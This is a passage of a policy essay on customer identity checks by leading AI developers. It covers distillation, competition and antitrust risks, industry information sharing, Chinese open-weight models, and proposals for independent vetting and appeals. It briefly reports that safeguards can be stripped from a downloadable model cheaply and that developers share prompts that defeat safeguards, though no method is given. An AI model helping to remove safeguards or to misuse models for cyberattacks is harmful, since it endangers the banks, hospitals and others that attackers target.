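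Approving checking services could also favour the largest cloud companies. If the only approved services belonged to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a neocloud would have to pay a competitor for its checks and hand over its list of customers. It would still save nearly $2 million a year, but the competitor could use the list to try to win those customers. Regulators can avoid this by requiring the checking company to be independent of any cloud provider, or by forbidding it to use the names for anything except the checks.

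## Do customer checks protect the leading model developers?

The cost of customer checks is a smaller worry for OpenAI and Anthropic than for a small cloud company, because both already monitor requests and can pay an outside firm to inspect identity documents. The main worry with model developers is that many of their customers are also rivals. A software firm may build its product on Claude while Anthropic sells something similar, or use GPT while training its own model. When a developer checks such a customer, it decides what a competitor may use and learns something about that competitor's plans.

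### Terms that forbid competing models

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their services to build competing models. Chinese developers broke this rule on a large scale through distillation. Toner (2026), an AI-policy researcher, told a Senate committee that these developers aimed to train models that would compete directly with the American ones.

The rule applies equally to small American firms. Suppose a 12-person firm in Pittsburgh wants a small model that sorts insurance claims. It could send 200,000 old claims to a leading model, collect the answers and train the small model on them, which is also distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI accept that distillation itself is a legitimate research technique, but the firm may still be breaking its contract. If it used to pay the developer to sort claims, the developer could plausibly call it a competitor, because the firm's own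 model now does that work.

A developer can hardly enforce the rule against someone it knows only by an email address and a card number. OpenAI's business check makes enforcement easier because OpenAI can ask customers on the form what they intend to do. An honest firm would write that it is training a claims model, which gives OpenAI a reason to refuse. A distiller with false papers would lie about its purpose. The Cato Institute predicts that customer checks in AI will "filter for candor, more so than criminality".

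OpenAI does not explain its refusals in detail, so the Pittsburgh firm could not tell whether OpenAI considered it a security risk or a rival. None of the complaints on OpenAI's forum about failed checks shows that OpenAI turned a customer away for competing with it, but a customer turned away for that reason would have no way to find out.

### What forms and logs reveal

In November 2026 the Cato Institute illustrated the information problem with the example of a company seeking a business contract with an AI lab. Because the lab must monitor customers who do cybersecurity work, it asks how many accounts the company wants, what share of them it will use for such work, and what the work involves. The lab also keeps the company's logs for at least 30 days. Cato warns that the answers may expose the company's product plans.

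As a hypothetical example, if the company asks for 300 accounts and expects to use 80% of them for security work, the lab learns that about 240 people do that work. If it asks for 900 accounts three months later and mentions medical devices, the lab can guess that the company is about to start selling to hospitals. A lab planning its own security product for hospitals would find that useful.

The lab would know some of this anyway, since it bills the company every month and usually holds the last month's requests. A duty to check customers would add the stated purpose, the forecast and the list of owners. The forecast is the most valuable, because logs show only what a customer has already done. The duty would add much more for a customer whose contract had barred the lab from keeping any content.

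Cato also expects some companies to avoid security work to escape the extra scrutiny. That would leave fewer firms finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, and less competition for a lab that sold such services itself. The prediction is plausible for a firm that does a little security work on the side, but a firm that does only security work can't avoid the questions except by using another model.

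### Early access for chosen partners

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to models that are closed to everyone else. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a July 2026 newsletter article, reports an argument first made on the competition-policy site ProMarket that the arrangement could breach Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. The article adds that the project's largest members have invested in the developers. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI.

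If two security consultancies bid for work at the same bank and only one can use Mythos, that one can find holes the other misses and may win the contract as a result. The head start from any one model is short, however. Anthropic's first Mythos model went to partners in April. By September an American developer had reported that a free, downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). But Anthropic had released a stronger Mythos to its partners in June. A partner that receives every new version can stay ahead of excluded rivals for years, even if its lead is never more than several months.

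Cato opposes broad customer checks, but calls it sensible for a lab to know exactly who uses its most capable systems when it gives a few partners early access. On competition grounds this is an odd exception, because early access is where a developer can do most to help one firm against another. The harm comes from how the developer chooses its partners. Checking their identities does little harm, but it does nothing to make that choice fair.

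### Sharing the names of suspected distillers

A customer refused by one developer can try the others, but if the developers agreed on whom to refuse, the customer would lose access to them all at once. Distillers spread their requests over several models, which gives the developers a good reason to cooperate. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg, April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft in 2023.

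Cooperation among members of the Frontier Model Forum is limited. Its *Progress Update* describes exchanges of security weaknesses and of prompts that defeat safeguards, and says the forum's procedures comply with antitrust law. But according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. No start-ups or other small companies belong to the forum, so a small developer cannot use the warnings and has no say if members ever discuss a customer that is also its partner.

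How risky the sharing is under US law depends on what the companies share and what they agree to do about it.

| What the developers do | Example | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| Share technical signs of an attack | Internet addresses, hashes of prompts | Usually lawful, by analogy with cybersecurity |
| Share commercial facts about customers | Names, contracts, amounts bought | Riskier, since rivals could use them to compete less or to win customers |
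| Agree to refuse a customer | All close its accounts on the same day | Could be an illegal boycott |
| Agree to hold back a model | All wait 60 days before release | Could be an illegal limit on output |

The analogy comes from a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. The agencies have no equivalent statement for AI. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central.

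Senior officials say companies need no special antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited the leading labs to bring their concerns to him. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson told an audience in Washington, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He was responding to a much larger request than permission to share suspects' names. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

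Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Guidance would help, but it cannot bind the states or private plaintiffs. That gap matters because the leading developers have already been sued over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

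The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which Senators Schiff and Banks (2026) proposed in July, would go further by exempting companies that exchange information about serious AI security risks in good faith and solely for that purpose. Representative Latta had offered a similar exemption in June, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The risks listed in the senators' bill include theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by companies they control, when it seriously threatens national security. A company that receives the information would have to limit its use for other purposes, and in a lawsuit the companies would have to prove their good faith.

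These limits would probably deny protection to developers that shared the Pittsburgh firm's name just because it was training a competing model. The bill's clause on sharing also does not permit boycotts or exchanges of price information. But a separate clause would let companies agree to limit the release or use of AI after notifying the Justice Department, and the express ban on boycotts does not cover that clause. Developers might therefore agree to withhold a model from a whole class of customers, who might never learn of the agreement because the notices would be exempt from public disclosure. If sued, the developers would still have to prove that they acted only for security, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop them.

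Just Security considers such abuse highly unlikely. Its contributors are not neutral, because their organisation advised the bill's sponsors, but the burden of proof is a serious safeguard. Extending the ban on boycotts to both clauses would make the bill safer with little downside.

An American exemption would not protect anyone in Europe from EU competition law, which covers informal coordination as well as formal agreements. A senior Commission official recently stressed that an exchange of information can be enough to bring a case, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). The official was discussing software that sets prices, and hashed prompts are very different from prices. Names and purchase volumes are more similar because they reveal who buys from whom. EU law can also permit cooperation that benefits consumers if it restricts competition no more than necessary. A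 developer that shared a person's name would also need a legal basis under data-protection law.

### How the pieces add up to a moat

The critics' case is strongest when it combines these practices, none of which looks disastrous alone. A new firm often needs a leading model before it can build a product it can sell. To get access, it must describe its business to a company it hopes to compete with, and promise not to use what it buys to train a rival model. Larger competitors may already be using a stronger version, and a developer that refuses the new firm might share its suspicions with other developers.

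Criminals can lie on the forms. Cato expects understaffed agencies to avoid difficult foreign cases and pursue start-ups, for which compliance is disproportionately expensive. It says this could create a "moat for the incumbent AI companies". It prefers tougher penalties for cybercrime, better-funded investigators and support for basic security, and argues that governments have not properly tested these alternatives.

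One of the Chamber's experts noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety". AI Central applies this point to the labs, because a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model clears it.

The weak point in this argument is that its sources describe incentives and legal risks, but none documents a newcomer that failed because a lab misused its file. Such misuse would be hard to see from outside, so the lack of a known case is only modest reassurance. Without one, though, the argument supports safeguards better than it supports having no checks.

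### The case for checking anyway

A developer has to recover the cost of training a model from its customers. If training costs $1 billion and the developer sells a quadrillion tokens before the model is out of date, it must recover $1 per million tokens. A competitor that copies the model's abilities for $50 million and sells as many tokens needs to recover only 5 cents per million. If everyone could copy models at that price, few investors would fund original ones. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, makes a similar point about foreign competitors that benefit from American research without a comparable investment, and also warns Congress against discouraging legitimate research.

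US officials estimate that such copying costs American labs billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. The figure is hard to assess without knowing how many users of cheap Chinese models would otherwise have paid American prices. Many would probably have bought less, or nothing. The argument about investment would still hold if the losses were smaller. It justifies stopping large-scale copying but gives little support to a ban on a claims-sorting model.

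Public safety is a stronger defence of customer checks. A developer that serves its own model can block dangerous requests, but it loses that control once someone copies the abilities into a model that anyone can download. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computing. It also describes break-ins at several South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Identity checks at OpenAI or Anthropic would not have stopped that attacker, but they might have delayed the DeepSeek model's development to the extent that it had learned from American models.

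Defenders can use the time before other models catch up to repair software. According to Just Security, Meserole testified that the American lead had shrunk from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six, partly because of distillation. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that downloadable models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyberattack skills by mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. If better checks restored two of those months, hospitals and banks would have two more months to install repairs. Nobody has measured how much of that lead customer checks could restore.

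A third argument is that a legal duty could be fairer to customers. Without one, developers would still run the present checks under contracts they write themselves. A public rule could entitle the Pittsburgh firm to reasons for a refusal, a deadline and an appeal to someone other than the developer. This is the best reply to the claim that checks only protect incumbents, because leaving the checks to developers' discretion suits incumbents at least as well.

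But government involvement does not guarantee those protections, and a rule is fairer than private discretion only if it binds officials as well as developers. The June order against Anthropic came in an unpublished letter, and the list of exempt organisations that followed had no published criteria.

### Customers who download a model instead

Both cases assume that people need the leading developers' models. Anyone can run an open-weight model without telling its developer who they are, and use of these models has grown quickly. The National Law Review reports that Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens handled in mid-2026 by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. It also reports that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and that Qwen is the base for about 40% of new adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing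 them. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service for switching between models, so they are probably more interested in cheap alternatives than most businesses. But OpenRouter's figures miss everyone who runs a model on their own machines. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives two examples. Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures would not show this use.

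These examples come from the report that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November 2026. The chairs compare Chinese models to the cheap Huawei equipment that small American phone companies bought and that Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they want a national effort to build American open-weight models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

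There is little sign that identity checks drove these companies to Chinese models. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, told the committees that they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. A five-minute passport check is minor by comparison, and companies as large as Airbnb would pass it easily. Checks probably matter more to a security researcher who wants privacy, or to a small firm that has already failed one.

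The fear of losing access altogether may have a greater effect. In June President Macron of France warned the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, their companies would suffer too. Government controls on customers could weaken the leading developers by making a downloadable model look like the safer choice. This would hurt American incumbents but not necessarily help small American developers, since the customers would mostly move to Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu.

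Open-weight models weaken the critics' case, because the Pittsburgh firm can build its claims model on Qwen without asking OpenAI. If OpenAI excludes it, the firm loses the difference in quality between the models, which may be nothing for sorting claims. A consultancy that looks for software vulnerabilities loses more, because a few months' difference in model ability can determine whether it finds one. Open-weight models also weaken the safety case for checks, which can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but cannot prevent it once someone releases a comparable open-weight model.

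If checks stopped distillation, Chinese open-weight models would improve more slowly, and firms that the leading developers refused would have poorer alternatives. Checks that fail to stop it do little to entrench anyone. The better the checks work, the more it matters whether the developers refuse customers fairly.

Chinese open-weight models could also become less available as an alternative for political reasons. Cursor's coding model Composer 2 runs on a base from Moonshot, but Cursor has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops its own Grok models, so Cursor has a possible replacement that a small independent firm may lack. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.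 Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese models while Washington prepared sanctions on some of their developers.

American developers, including Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab, also publish open-weight models, but Uren judges these models inferior to the Chinese ones. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open-weight models encourage competition and give customers more control. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, opposes both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. A ban without a good American replacement would leave small firms more dependent on the developers that check them, which critics of checks fear most.

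### Taking the decision away from a competitor

An independent vetting body would deal with the most obvious conflict. The security consultancy would send the body its ownership papers and a description of its work, and the body would tell the developer only that the firm had passed, for what type of work and until what date. The developer would not see the firm's plans, but it would still see and log the firm's requests, because it has to watch for misuse. The body's files would tempt thieves, so it should delete most papers once it has made a decision. The leading developers should not control the body, so the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the incumbents, would be a poor host.

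Limits on reuse would cover the logs and any forms the developer sees. Security staff could use them to investigate misuse, but product and sales teams could not open them. Violations would be easy to conceal, because a product that resembles a customer's plan may be a coincidence. The Schiff–Banks bill addresses this problem for information shared between companies by requiring a company that wants legal protection to prove its purpose. A customer-check rule could require the same of a developer that launched a product soon after its product staff opened a competitor's file.

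Published criteria would have to separate security reasons for refusing customers from competitive ones. A developer could state that it refuses companies controlled from certain countries, and separately define the competing models it will not help customers build. If "competing" meant a general-purpose model of similar ability, the Pittsburgh firm would know its claims model was allowed. The developer need not publish the traffic patterns it uses to detect distillers, since they could use that information to avoid detection. It could publish how many customers it refused for each reason.

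An appeal would have to be quick, so a ten-day limit would be better than a thorough review that took three months. If the customer competes with the developer, somebody outside the developer should decide the appeal. The customer should keep its existing access in the meantime, unless there is evidence of serious harm. A customer suspected of distilling the model could keep extracting answers during its appeal, but a cap on its daily requests would limit the damage.

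The government could also take over naming foreign distillers. Senator Bill Hagerty's BLADE Act would require the executive branch to identify them, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026). If the government published the list, developers could refuse the companies on it without conspiring with their rivals, and developers outside the Frontier Model Forum could use it too. A company listed by mistake would face refusal everywhere, so it would need a way to get off the list.

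None of this would help a firm that wants to distil a leading American model openly. The House chairs recommend "lawful access" to such models for training American open-weight ones, which Uren thinks would horrify OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbyists. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* likewise calls for a legal way for American companies to turn the leading models' abilities into cheaper models that they own. Developers could sell licences for this, priced to recover part of the training cost and excluding answers about weapons or cyberattacks. They would then have a reason to check a buyer's identity but not to refuse the buyer for competing with them.
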